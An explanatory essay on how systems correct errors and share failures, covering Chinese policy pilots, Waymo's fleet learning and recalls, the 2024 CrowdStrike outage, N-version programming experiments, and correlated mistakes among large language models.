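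A central government can also compare many sites and stop a policy before it does harm everywhere. About 46% of the completed pilots were not extended beyond the trial, although ministries had thought all of them promising. Wang and Yang show that the trials were biased, but they do not estimate how China would have fared without any pilots, so the trials may still have prevented many worse mistakes.

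When the central government selects policies, even a good policy needs Beijing's approval to continue. In the 1980s some local reformers gave depositors control of rural financial institutions and let informal lending grow. The central government reversed this in the 1990s. In the 2000s it also ended a local scheme that gave migrants a status between temporary and full residence. These decisions may have been right, but once Beijing stops a policy everywhere, no county is left where results could show that stopping it was a mistake.

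The preferences of Beijing and local officials also determined which experiments succeeded. Heilmann found that experiments worked well where political elites could benefit from new kinds of business, but largely failed to improve the provision of social goods. Providing those goods required strict enforcement from above and active supervision by the public.

### Fewer pilots and closer control since 2013

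In November 1980 the party leader Hu Yaobang told local governments that they could act without instructions if they saw fit, and could argue with Beijing when it was wrong. They have much less freedom now. Ministries started fewer than ten pilots a year in the 1980s and 1990s and 76 in 2013, but by 2020 the number had fallen by almost half, partly because many ministries took direct control of their local branches. Wang and Yang found that these ministries then ran significantly fewer pilots, as the model of Qian and colleagues would predict.

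Local experiments outside the official pilots have also become relatively less common. Between 2004 and 2020, 82% of the policies that Chinese cities carried out had started locally, and most of those never involved the central government. But after 2013, the share of policies that came from above rose by 40%. Luo, Wang and Yang (2026), summarizing the same research, report that local governments also became twice as likely to copy central directives word for word. Before 2013, officials who introduced more new policies had better chances of promotion. That advantage has since disappeared, and officials who carry out central orders quickly and thoroughly now have a similar one.

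Luo and colleagues studied the effects on industrial policy, where they could compare each policy with the local economy. Policies from above suited local industries 18 to 22% less well than policies from below, which made them less effective. For example, Beijing's targets led provinces with little wind to build unprofitable wind farms. Luo and colleagues estimate that such mismatches cost about 400 billion yuan in lost output, and that the costs of centralization were more than four times its benefits. These are rough calculations for one area of policy, and they leave out aims such as national security, for which Beijing might accept slower growth. The data end in 2020, so they cannot show whether the central government has since noticed the cost and loosened its control.

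## Driverless car fleets that learn centrally

Beijing can order every county to adopt a policy, but thousands of officials still carry it out in their own ways. Waymo, the driverless taxi company that belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, has much tighter control over its cars. It owns more than 4,000, all running versions of the same software, and can change how they all drive within days. This allows fleet learning, in which one operator collects failures from all its machines and sends them the same revised software, so a mistake made by a car in Phoenix can also be corrected in a car in Atlanta.

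Fleet learning is the strongest challenge to the idea that correcting errors requires many independent variants. Waymo's cars are nearly a single variant, yet they crash much less often than human drivers, who all drive differently.

### From one mistake to a new version

A correction usually goes through these steps:

1. A car records an event, and Waymo's monitoring flags it, or a passenger, police officer or school reports it.
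2. Staff group it with similar events and judge how serious it is.
3. Engineers replay it in a simulator, changing details such as the speed of other cars, to see when the software fails.
4. They rewrite part of the software or retrain it on more examples.
5. They test the new version on the same event and on a library of older ones, in case the change has made something else worse.
6. Waymo sends the new version to some of the cars and then to the rest.

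The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), publishes the reports that companies file when they recall a vehicle. The reports describe faults in useful detail, even for software recalls, which are largely a formality because the cars never go back to a garage and have often received the new software before the company files the report.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a software error involving school buses, which American drivers must stop for while children get on or off. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software that predicted other road users' behavior in a new way. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out.

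Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September. In October engineers looked into why cars were passing school buses more often, found the cause and wrote a correction. On 30 October a safety committee decided not to wait for the next regular release, and the correction reached all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The cars had received 12 citations by then, but had not hit anyone.

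In this case, engineers diagnosed the fault, which came from a new feature interacting with an old one. Retraining can correct errors without a diagnosis. Much of a driverless car's software consists of neural networks, which learn from recorded driving instead of following written rules. If a network often misjudges people on scooters, engineers can add thousands of scooter recordings to its training data. Training then adjusts the network's internal numbers until the error shrinks, without anyone finding out which numbers were wrong. People still have to notice the error, collect similar cases and decide what the car should have done.

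Comparing candidate versions in a simulator and releasing the best is a kind of selection, and it lets Waymo try variants without putting them all on the road. However, the candidates share most of their code, and the tests cover only situations that somebody included. The August 2025 release presumably passed its tests. Waymo gave it to some cars before others, but the first known failure came after most of the fleet had it.

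Tesla relies more on retraining. In 2024 it began replacing some 300,000 lines of handwritten code in its customers' driver-assistance software with a neural network that turns camera images into steering and braking. Cars send back video clips, including some from moments when the driver took over. Tesla has millions of cars on the road, so they can encounter rare situations much sooner than Waymo's. But a person supervises most of those cars, so Tesla has to infer what would have happened if nobody had stepped in. Engineers also find it harder to explain what a single large network did, or to change one behavior without affecting others.

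### How soon a fleet meets a rare event

Suppose a dangerous situation occurs once in 10 million miles. A person who drives 13,000 miles a year would meet it about once in 770 years, so drivers can't count on learning to handle it from their own experience. In October 2025, when NHTSA began investigating the school-bus incidents, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the fleet would have met the situation about every five weeks.

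The fleet has since grown. Waymo had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026 and 271.3 million by the end of June, which is about 3.9 million miles a week. At that rate, the fleet meets the situation every 18 days on average. Waymo wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. If each drove as far as a Waymo car does now, the fleet would meet the situation about twice a week.

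The actual wait varies randomly. The present fleet would need 54 days, about three times the average interval, to have a 95% chance of meeting the situation at least once.

Human drivers as a group have far more experience than Waymo. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so they would meet a situation that arises once every 10 million miles about 320,000 times a year. But hardly any of them learn from the others' encounters, and some die in their own. Waymo's advantage comes from pooling its experience.

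That advantage shrinks for rarer events. At its present rate of driving, Waymo's fleet would encounter an event that happens once in 10 billion miles about once in 49 years. The calculation also assumes that events are scattered evenly over the miles driven, but a city-wide blackout affects every car there at once, and years of ordinary driving may not show how the cars will respond.

### How many failures come before the fix

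A larger fleet finds a fault sooner, but it also has more failures while engineers work on it:

expected failures before the fix = number of cars × failures per car per week × weeks until the fix

In the school-bus case, about eight weeks passed between the first known failure and the last car's update. The fleet of 3,067 cars received 12 citations in that time, or about one per 2,000 car-weeks. At that rate, a single car with the same fault would have received a citation about every 39 years, and its owner might never have realised that anything was wrong. A fleet of 20,000 cars could expect 78 citations in the same eight weeks. To keep the number at 12, Waymo would have to find and fix the fault in less than nine days.

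These figures are rough because the cars did not all get the new software on the same day and citations cover only the cases someone noticed. But the number of failures rises in proportion to fleet size, so an operator that grows fivefold has to make corrections five times as fast to keep that number from rising. That may be acceptable for faults that dent bumpers, but it would be much harder to accept for a fault that kills people.

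The operator can cut the delay to almost nothing by keeping its cars away from the problem. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit, slowed down without stopping, and drove into the water. Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps that same day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. The restrictions reached every affected car by the end of the day, although NHTSA recorded that Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy. Unlike thousands of independent drivers, Waymo could protect its whole fleet after a single failure, before anyone had corrected the software.

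### Which fixes held

Waymo's other corrections have had mixed results:

| Fault | First known event | Start of the fix | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting gates and chains | December 2022 | November 2024 | Apparently; NHTSA closed its investigation in July 2025 |
| Misjudging a towed pickup | December 2023 | 20 December 2023 | Apparently |
| Driving on past school buses | 22 September 2025 | 5 November 2025 | No |
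| Stalling in a blackout | 20 December 2025 | Within days | Unclear |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | 11 April 2026 | 16 June 2026 | No |

A tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup at an odd angle when a Waymo car hit the pickup. A second Waymo car hit it a few minutes later. Waymo found that its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's path because the pickup and the tow truck pointed in different directions. *Waymo issues recall after two self driving cars hit the same truck* reports that the company began sending out a correction on 20 December. It later recalled 444 vehicles. Because both cars ran copies of one program, they were very likely to make the same mistake, though two human drivers might have made it too.

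Waymo took far longer to correct its cars' collisions with gates and chains. NHTSA knew of at least seven low-speed collisions with such barriers between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles in May 2025, after it had updated them. Fleet learning can evidently be slow when each failure does little damage.

NHTSA opened a new inquiry into Waymo in November 2026 because most of the school-bus incidents it knew of had happened after the software fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. NHTSA has not yet established why the later incidents happened.

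At least one of them had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal crash investigators, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a query to the company's remote staff about whether the bus had its signals on. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past. Correcting the driving software would not have prevented that answer. Five human drivers also passed the stopped bus, so independent drivers can share a bad habit too.

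The school district did much to uncover the problem. Austin's buses have cameras that film passing cars, and the district recorded 19 cases. Five came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. Waymo's monitoring had found the original fault, but the district could use its own cameras to check independently whether the correction worked. If only the operator collects evidence about its fleet, it may miss faults its monitoring was not designed to catch.

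Waymo's cars also depend on a shared group of remote staff, which led to a failure during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. The cars normally treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from these staff. With lights out across much of the city, so many cars sent requests at once that replies came late, and cars stood blocking junctions. Waymo suspended the service and soon announced an update that would give cars information about large power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. Only another blackout on that scale would properly test the update.

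Driving into closed freeway lanes has been the hardest fault to remove. On 11 April 2026 a car drove past ramp-closure signs into a construction zone in Phoenix, and on 19 April five cars made the same mistake, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced countermeasures. On 18 May seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* quotes Waymo's explanation that the software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

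Waymo again restricted freeway driving and began sending out new software on 16 June, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three cars entered a closed section of Route 101 on 5 November. California barred Waymo from its freeways six days later. The state complained of "recurring incursions" despite earlier corrections, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

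Waymo has since recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over a problem with closed lanes, and again because cars did not stay stopped when police directed them by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). When it announced the recalls, Waymo was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane problem and knew of no collisions or injuries from it.

A gate looks much the same from day to day, but road crews can close a lane in many ways. Waymo seems to have corrected the failures it had seen without preventing all the ones it hadn't. Any driver would face this difficulty, but when a human misreads a row of cones, there usually aren't six identical drivers nearby making the same mistake.

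### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Despite these faults, Waymo's overall record is very good. Waymo compares its crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles in five areas with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same places. It counts crashes regardless of fault, leaves out freeways, and adjusts the human rate to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also assumes that human drivers fail to report 32% of their crashes with any injury.

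| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | about 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The limits allow for chance in the number of Waymo crashes but not for errors in the human figures, which could matter more. For example, human drivers may report a different share of crashes in San Francisco than nationwide. Waymo has also driven too few miles for a separate comparison of deaths, and its cities get little snow. Nearly half of its miles in California carry no passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*), which leaves fewer people in the car to be hurt. But airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set them off fell by the same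 percentage.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, published its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counts crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little, its rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. IIHS had to judge which crashes people would have reported, so its figures also involve some guesswork.

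Insurance claims suggest that little of Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers comes from including people in old cars with few safety features. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving the latest generation of cars, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

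The evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver is strong, but it is weaker evidence for fleet learning, because a computer that never drinks, texts or falls asleep might do well without learning from its crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier comparison over 7.1 million miles that found 80% fewer injury crashes. The figure is now 82%, after nearly forty times as many miles. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because the cars have since moved into new cities and Waymo has changed how it calculates the human rate. Still, fleet learning seems to have done more to help Waymo expand without becoming less safe than to lower its crash rate.

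Averaging all software versions together also hides temporary faults, because a bad release that lasted eight weeks would barely change an average taken over several years. IIHS considers the current federal data too poor to monitor a large expansion continuously, partly because companies are not required to report how far their cars drive. Only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so researchers cannot calculate comparable crash rates for Tesla or any other company.

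### What the end of Cruise corrected

Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, was Waymo's main American rival until 2023. On 2 October that year a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it believed the company had withheld information about the dragging.

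In November Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that a car would stay where it was after such a crash. Fleet learning dealt with the software, but no update could repair the company's relations with regulators. Cruise's chief executive resigned, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and money it would take to expand in an increasingly competitive market.

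Competition between fleets therefore removed an operator whose failings went beyond its software. San Francisco kept its driverless taxis because Waymo had its own cars, managers and safety staff. If Cruise had been the only operator, California would have had to choose between trusting it and having no driverless service.

Selection between two large companies is crude, however. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise and 89 involving Waymo, but these figures can't show which fleet was safer without Cruise's mileage. A regulator's decision and a parent company's budget determined the outcome, and General Motors might have closed Cruise for financial reasons even without the regulator's decision. Alchian argued that firms survive by making money, whatever the reason they make it, but in this case survival depended on having an owner willing to fund losses.

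Rival fleets can also test choices that are hard to reverse. Waymo's cars use lasers and radar as well as cameras, while Tesla's use only cameras, which is cheaper. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and dust. Retraining may help the software interpret blurred images better, but it cannot add lasers to cars already sold. Neither company could learn from its own fleet alone whether cameras are enough, but comparing the two fleets should show it. If cameras are enough, Tesla should be able to offer equally safe rides for less.

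Human drivers are still the largest alternative to any of these fleets. When California barred Waymo from its freeways, most traffic carried on as usual because people drove nearly all of it. Suspending the company would be much harder in a city where it ran most of the cars and many residents no longer knew how to drive.

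## The 2024 CrowdStrike outage and the limits of independent software

Waymo can protect its whole fleet of driverless taxis within a day because one company controls the software in every car. CrowdStrike, an American security company, similarly controls part of the software on millions of customers' computers. On 19 July 2024 it sent a faulty file to many of these computers at once, crashing them. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts the number at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The disruption was far greater than that share suggests, because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services such as airlines and hospitals.

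### The faulty file

CrowdStrike's program, the Falcon sensor, monitors a computer for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer rather than just one program.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two channels for updating the sensor. New code went first to the company's own computers, then to early adopters and finally to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Descriptions of new threats went out much faster, without these stages, so that the sensor could keep up with attackers. The faulty file came through this faster channel.

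The underlying mistake was already five months old. In February 2024 CrowdStrike released version 7.11 of the sensor, which could detect attacks that misuse named pipes, a mechanism that Windows programs use to exchange data. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains what went wrong:

1. The definition of the new threat descriptions listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them.
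2. In CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases, and in the first four descriptions it sent to customers, field 21 contained a wildcard. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never looked up the missing value.
3. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two more descriptions, and one of them required a particular value in field 21. The program that checks such files before release let it through, because that program also assumed that there would be 21 values.
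4. The sensor tried to read a 21st value, reached past the end of the list into invalid memory, and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike had several layers of checks, but none compared the definition with the code. Another check of the same kind would have missed the mistake too.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Computers that were offline during that time were unaffected, as were Macs and Linux machines. Staying a version or two behind did not protect customers whose sensor was version 7.11 or later, because the file went to all of those versions.

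Withdrawing the file did not restore the machines that already had it. The sensor had saved the file to disk, and its kernel driver loads early when a computer starts, so a machine could crash again before it downloaded the correction. GeekWire reported that the remedy was to start each machine in safe mode and delete the file. By 29 July about 99% of Windows sensors were back online.

### What the outage cost

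The best-known estimate of losses from the outage is $5.4 billion, from Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024). It covers direct losses at the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, excluding Microsoft. Parametrix, which sells insurance against such outages, used a model based on the past performance of cloud services and its monitoring of 6,000 technology businesses, rather than adding up the companies' accounts.

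The outage disrupted about a quarter of the Fortune 500, according to Parametrix's *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024). The six airlines lost an average of $143 million each, while 130 manufacturers together lost only $36 million. Healthcare companies had the largest total loss, at $1.94 billion. These estimates exclude knock-on losses at other firms, as well as losses at smaller companies and public hospitals, so the full cost was probably higher.

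Insurers expected to pay for only a small part of the losses. Parametrix estimated the Fortune 500's insured losses at $540 million to $1.08 billion. Fortune (2024) reports two other estimates of insured losses, $300 million to $1 billion from the broker Guy Carpenter and $400 million to $1.5 billion from the analytics firm CyberCube.

### An hour's wait

A staged release sends a change to a small group first, so that old and new versions run side by side before everyone changes. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the 8.5 million machines and waited an hour before sending it to the rest, about 85,000 machines would have crashed. If it had noticed the crashes within that hour, the rest would never have received the file. If losses had fallen in proportion, the Fortune 500 would have lost $54 million instead of $5.4 billion.

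CrowdStrike could have stopped the release without knowing anything about field 21. It would have needed to see only that machines with the new file were crashing and the others were not. It could have selected between the two variants first and diagnosed the fault later.

When the file is sound, waiting leaves 99% of the machines without the new protection for an extra hour. Suppose attackers break into one unprotected machine in 100,000 every hour. Waiting then allows about 84 break-ins per update, but it prevents 8,415,000 crashes each time an update is as bad as the one in July. If a break-in does as much damage as a crash, waiting is worthwhile as long as more than about one update in 100,000 is that bad. Against a fast-spreading attack that reaches one machine in 100 every hour, waiting allows 84,150 break-ins and is worthwhile only if more than about one update in 100 is that bad.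 Break-ins can also do much more damage than crashes, which strengthens the case for speed. A sensible operator might therefore delay most updates and keep a faster route for emergencies.

Somebody also has to watch the first group separately. CrowdStrike notes that the number of connected sensors normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so losing 1% of them might not stand out in the total.

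Staging also catches only the faults that show up during the wait. The mismatch between 20 and 21 had already gone through a staged release in February, as part of CrowdStrike's sensor code. No machine crashed then, because nothing used field 21.

### Repairs since 2024

CrowdStrike fixed the fault within weeks. The sensor now checks the length of the list before reading from it, and the company's tests try a specific value in every field. CrowdStrike also began releasing its threat files in stages. According to SecurityWeek, its vice president Adam Meyers told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that the files now go out gradually to progressively larger groups, and that CrowdStrike can withdraw a change before it reaches most customers.

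Customers can now choose when and where to install threat files, and VentureBeat reports that they can also stay on a chosen version. CRN Asia's *CrowdStrike CEO* reports that by July 2025 the sensor could detect repeated crashes and automatically switch the machine to safe mode. This ability may matter as much as staging, since most of the delay in 2024 came after CrowdStrike withdrew the file.

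Microsoft has been making it easier for security companies to keep their software out of the kernel. On 17 November 2026, it made its Windows endpoint security platform generally available on Windows 11, as Microsoft's *What's next* announced. The platform reduces reliance on kernel components but does not by itself remove them from existing products. If many security companies build on it, a fault in this shared platform could affect all their products, including those of CrowdStrike's competitors.

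### The argument over software monoculture

The outage revived a two-decade-old warning. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), published by a trade association that had campaigned against Microsoft's monopoly, argued that the dominance of Microsoft Windows was a danger to society. Windows made up 94% of the consumer operating systems sold in the United States in 2002. Worms, which are programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, could spread so fast because nearly all the computers they reached had the same flaws. A spare computer protects against a random breakdown, but not against an attack that can reach both machines and exploit a flaw they share. To protect against such attacks, Geer and colleagues wanted different kinds of computers and operating systems, much as farmers grow more than one crop.

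One reply was that diversity costs money. In Geer and Aucsmith's exchange *Monoculture* (2003), Dave Aucsmith pointed out that airlines standardize their fleets to make aircraft cheaper to buy, run and maintain, rather than flying as many types as possible in case a design defect grounds one of them.

Another objection, from RedMonk (2003), was that a company with two operating systems has two sets of flaws to track. That burden has since grown. By CrowdStrike's count, Microsoft's monthly security updates covered 415 flaws in August 2026 and 1,413 in October.

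Bruce Schneier, one of Geer's co-authors, later became much less sure of their argument. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he observed that the Storm worm had infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Computers with the same operating system still had different firewalls, settings and antivirus programs. He also thought that two operating systems were little better than one, since potatoes are protected by having hundreds of varieties. Two could even be worse, because an attacker could get into a network through a flaw in either one.

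Using two different systems instead of one makes break-ins more likely but complete outages less likely. Suppose each system has a 5% chance of failing each year, independently of the other. The chance that at least one fails is 9.75%, which is the relevant risk if breaking into either one exposes a company's secrets. The chance that both fail is 0.25%, which is the relevant risk if a hospital can carry on with half its computers.

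In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, Birman and Schneider (2009) defended a compromise in which everyone uses the same software but a program automatically makes each copy slightly different. An attack that works on one copy may then fail on another. This keeps most of the savings of standardization, but it would have done little in the July 2024 outage, when every copy was missing the same value.

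The outage supports Geer and colleagues only in part. There was no attacker, nothing spread from machine to machine, and Windows was not at fault. Market share was also a poor predictor of which machines would fail together, since the shared component was on fewer than 1% of Windows machines. But variation limited the damage. Parametrix found that software and IT companies, which mostly run their cloud services on Linux, were among the least affected. Of the technology firms it monitors, 700 reported interruptions that day, compared with about 300 on an ordinary working day and more than 1,000 in some earlier outages.

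### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Having two systems helps only if they fail at different times. To achieve this, computer scientists in the 1970s proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the versions vote on each answer. Its leading advocate, Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, conjectured that independent teams would rarely make errors that coincide.

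John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of this in 1986. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass a test of 200 inputs before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more.

The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 0.9% of the inputs. But the programs failed together too often for chance, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, used the same data to work out how often a majority would fail in a group of three:

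| | Failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| One version, on average | 698 |
| Three versions voting, as measured | 37 |
| Three versions voting, if failures were independent | at most 1.5 |

A group of three fails when two of its members fail on the same input. If each member failed independently on 0.000698 of the inputs, each of the three possible pairs would fail together on about 0.000698² of them. Voting would then have cut failures by a factor of more than 450, but it actually cut them by a factor of 19.

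### Why separate authors fail together

The students at the two universities did not copy one another. Their programs failed together because some inputs are harder than others. Call an input's difficulty the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's version gets it wrong. Two versions written separately then fail together at this rate:

joint failure rate = (average difficulty)² + variance in difficulty

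Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version of a program fails on a tenth of those but never on the rest. The average failure rate is 0.1%, so if failures were independent, two versions would fail together once in a million inputs. They actually fail together on 1% of the hard inputs, or once in 10,000 inputs overall, which is a hundred times as often. This happens even if the programmers work in complete isolation. The excess comes from the variance in difficulty between inputs, which would be zero only if every input were equally hard.

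One rule in the missile program gives a good example of a hard input. The rule depends on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. A natural method is to draw the circle through all three points and measure its radius. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), that radius is 13. But a circle of radius 5 around (5, 0) also contains all three, so a program that uses the natural method will wrongly decide that they don't fit inside a circle of radius 6. The method gives the right answer whenever the triangle has no obtuse angle, so testers can easily miss the mistake.

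Programs can fail together even when their mistakes differ. Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that many of the faults behind joint failures looked unrelated, and that some were in quite different parts of the programs. The same kind of input exposed them.

### Objections, and the case for voting anyway

Avizienis and several former students blamed the result on casual methods and classroom programmers, and argued that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. A later UCLA project found few identical faults but did not test whether failures coincided. The strongest evidence for Knight and Leveson's side is a NASA project in which four universities produced 20 versions by a method much like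 the one Avizienis recommended, and the failures were still not independent.

Voting is still useful despite this result, since a 19-fold improvement is large. Hatton (1997) argued in *N-version design versus one good version* that several ordinary versions are more reliable than one excellent version and cheaper in the long run. Littlewood and colleagues doubted that this holds generally. In the NASA data, voting reduced failures 64-fold under one set of conditions, but only two- to fivefold under the four sets of conditions in which single versions were most reliable. Nobody could have predicted this difference just from knowing that the teams had worked separately.

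The benefit of independent software versions is hardest to measure in life-critical systems, where it matters most. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish that versions of extremely reliable software fail independently. If two versions fail together once in a billion hours, engineers would have to wait about 114,000 years, on average, to see a joint failure.

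Voting would not have saved the computers that crashed in July 2024, because a faulty kernel driver crashes the machine before other software can outvote it. An airline could instead put CrowdStrike's software on half its check-in desks and a competitor's on the other half. Both halves would be unlikely to crash on the same morning, since the fault was a mismatch between two parts of CrowdStrike's own software. The two products would be more likely to miss the same well-disguised attack, because such attacks are hard for any security software to detect.

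AI has greatly reduced the cost of writing extra versions of a program. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the missile experiment with programs written by AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs they requested, 48 passed the 200 trial inputs, and 27 of those then made no mistakes on a million more. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs contained the circle mistake. The 21 programs that failed form 210 pairs, and in 121 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, often even though models from different companies had written them in different languages.

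Ron and colleagues conclude that voting is still useful, because groups of three programs failed 131 times on average, while single programs failed 387 times. Much of that gain came from outvoting one bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures. Without it, the single programs averaged 173 failures, not far above the groups of three. The students' programs gained much more from voting. Even without the worst of them, groups of three failed about an eleventh as often as single programs.

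## Shared errors among large language models

The coding agents that repeated Knight and Leveson's missile experiment ran on large language models from several companies, yet many of their programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Large language models learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets them answer questions, write and program. If they generally share their mistakes, a market with many competing AI products may contain only a few independent variants, and customers who leave a bad product may get the same errors from the next one.

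### Few developers, many products

Large language models may be less varied than their number suggests. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, mention a single leaderboard with more than 2,000 models. But only well-resourced organisations can afford to train the most capable ones, as Hammond and colleagues noted in 2025 in a passage that PromptRiskDB's *Homogeneity and correlated failures* reproduces. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, puts the number of major models at about three to five.

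Many companies build their products on another company's model, so two products with different names may use the same one. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) describes a report on this by the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen. If two products depend on one model or cloud service, an outage can stop both. Products that share no supplier can also make the same bad decision because their developers used similar training data. The report draws on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives, and does not estimate how often such failures happen or what they cost.

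Several things can make models alike even if they share no parts. Developers train them on much of the same public internet text, which contains popular misconceptions. They also use similar designs and adjust the models using people's ratings of their answers, which may reward the same habits across models. Spiro suggests these three causes but did not test them. Because people are slow and expensive, developers also use existing models to label or write training data for new ones, which can then pick up the old models' mistakes.

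Open-weight models add some variety. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so anyone can download a copy and run it. Several well-known ones are Chinese, including Alibaba's Qwen models and DeepSeek's models. A business that adopts one depends less on American developers' prices and decisions, and can retrain its copy for its own purposes. It can also keep its current version when the developer releases a faulty new one, an option that would have spared CrowdStrike's customers in 2024. But if thousands of businesses download the same file, they all get its faults, and each has to hear about a fault and deal with it alone, because nobody can correct every copy at once as Waymo can with its cars.

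### How often models give the same wrong answer

Kim and colleagues measured shared errors in more than 350 models, using their answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by both being right.

| | HELM leaderboard | Hugging Face leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
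| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer when both err | 60% | 42% |
| Expected from picking wrong answers at random | 33% | 13% |
| Pairs of models above that rate | 97.5% | 100% |

For a third dataset, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés suited 30 jobs, and Kim and colleagues rated a quarter of the 1,800 combinations by hand. They treated the difference between a model's rating and the human rating as the model's error. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. This is weaker evidence than the leaderboards, because any mistake in the human rating counts as an error by every model. If the human ratings were as unreliable as the models' ratings, and two models had unrelated errors, their measured errors would still have a correlation of 0.5.

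More accurate models had more errors in common. On HELM, the estimates imply that when two models of average accuracy both err, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time if they come from different companies and 62% if they come from the same one. For two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is 74%. A customer who buys the two best models from rival companies may therefore get less variety than one who buys two average models from a single company. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports the same pattern among AI agents in simulated financial markets.

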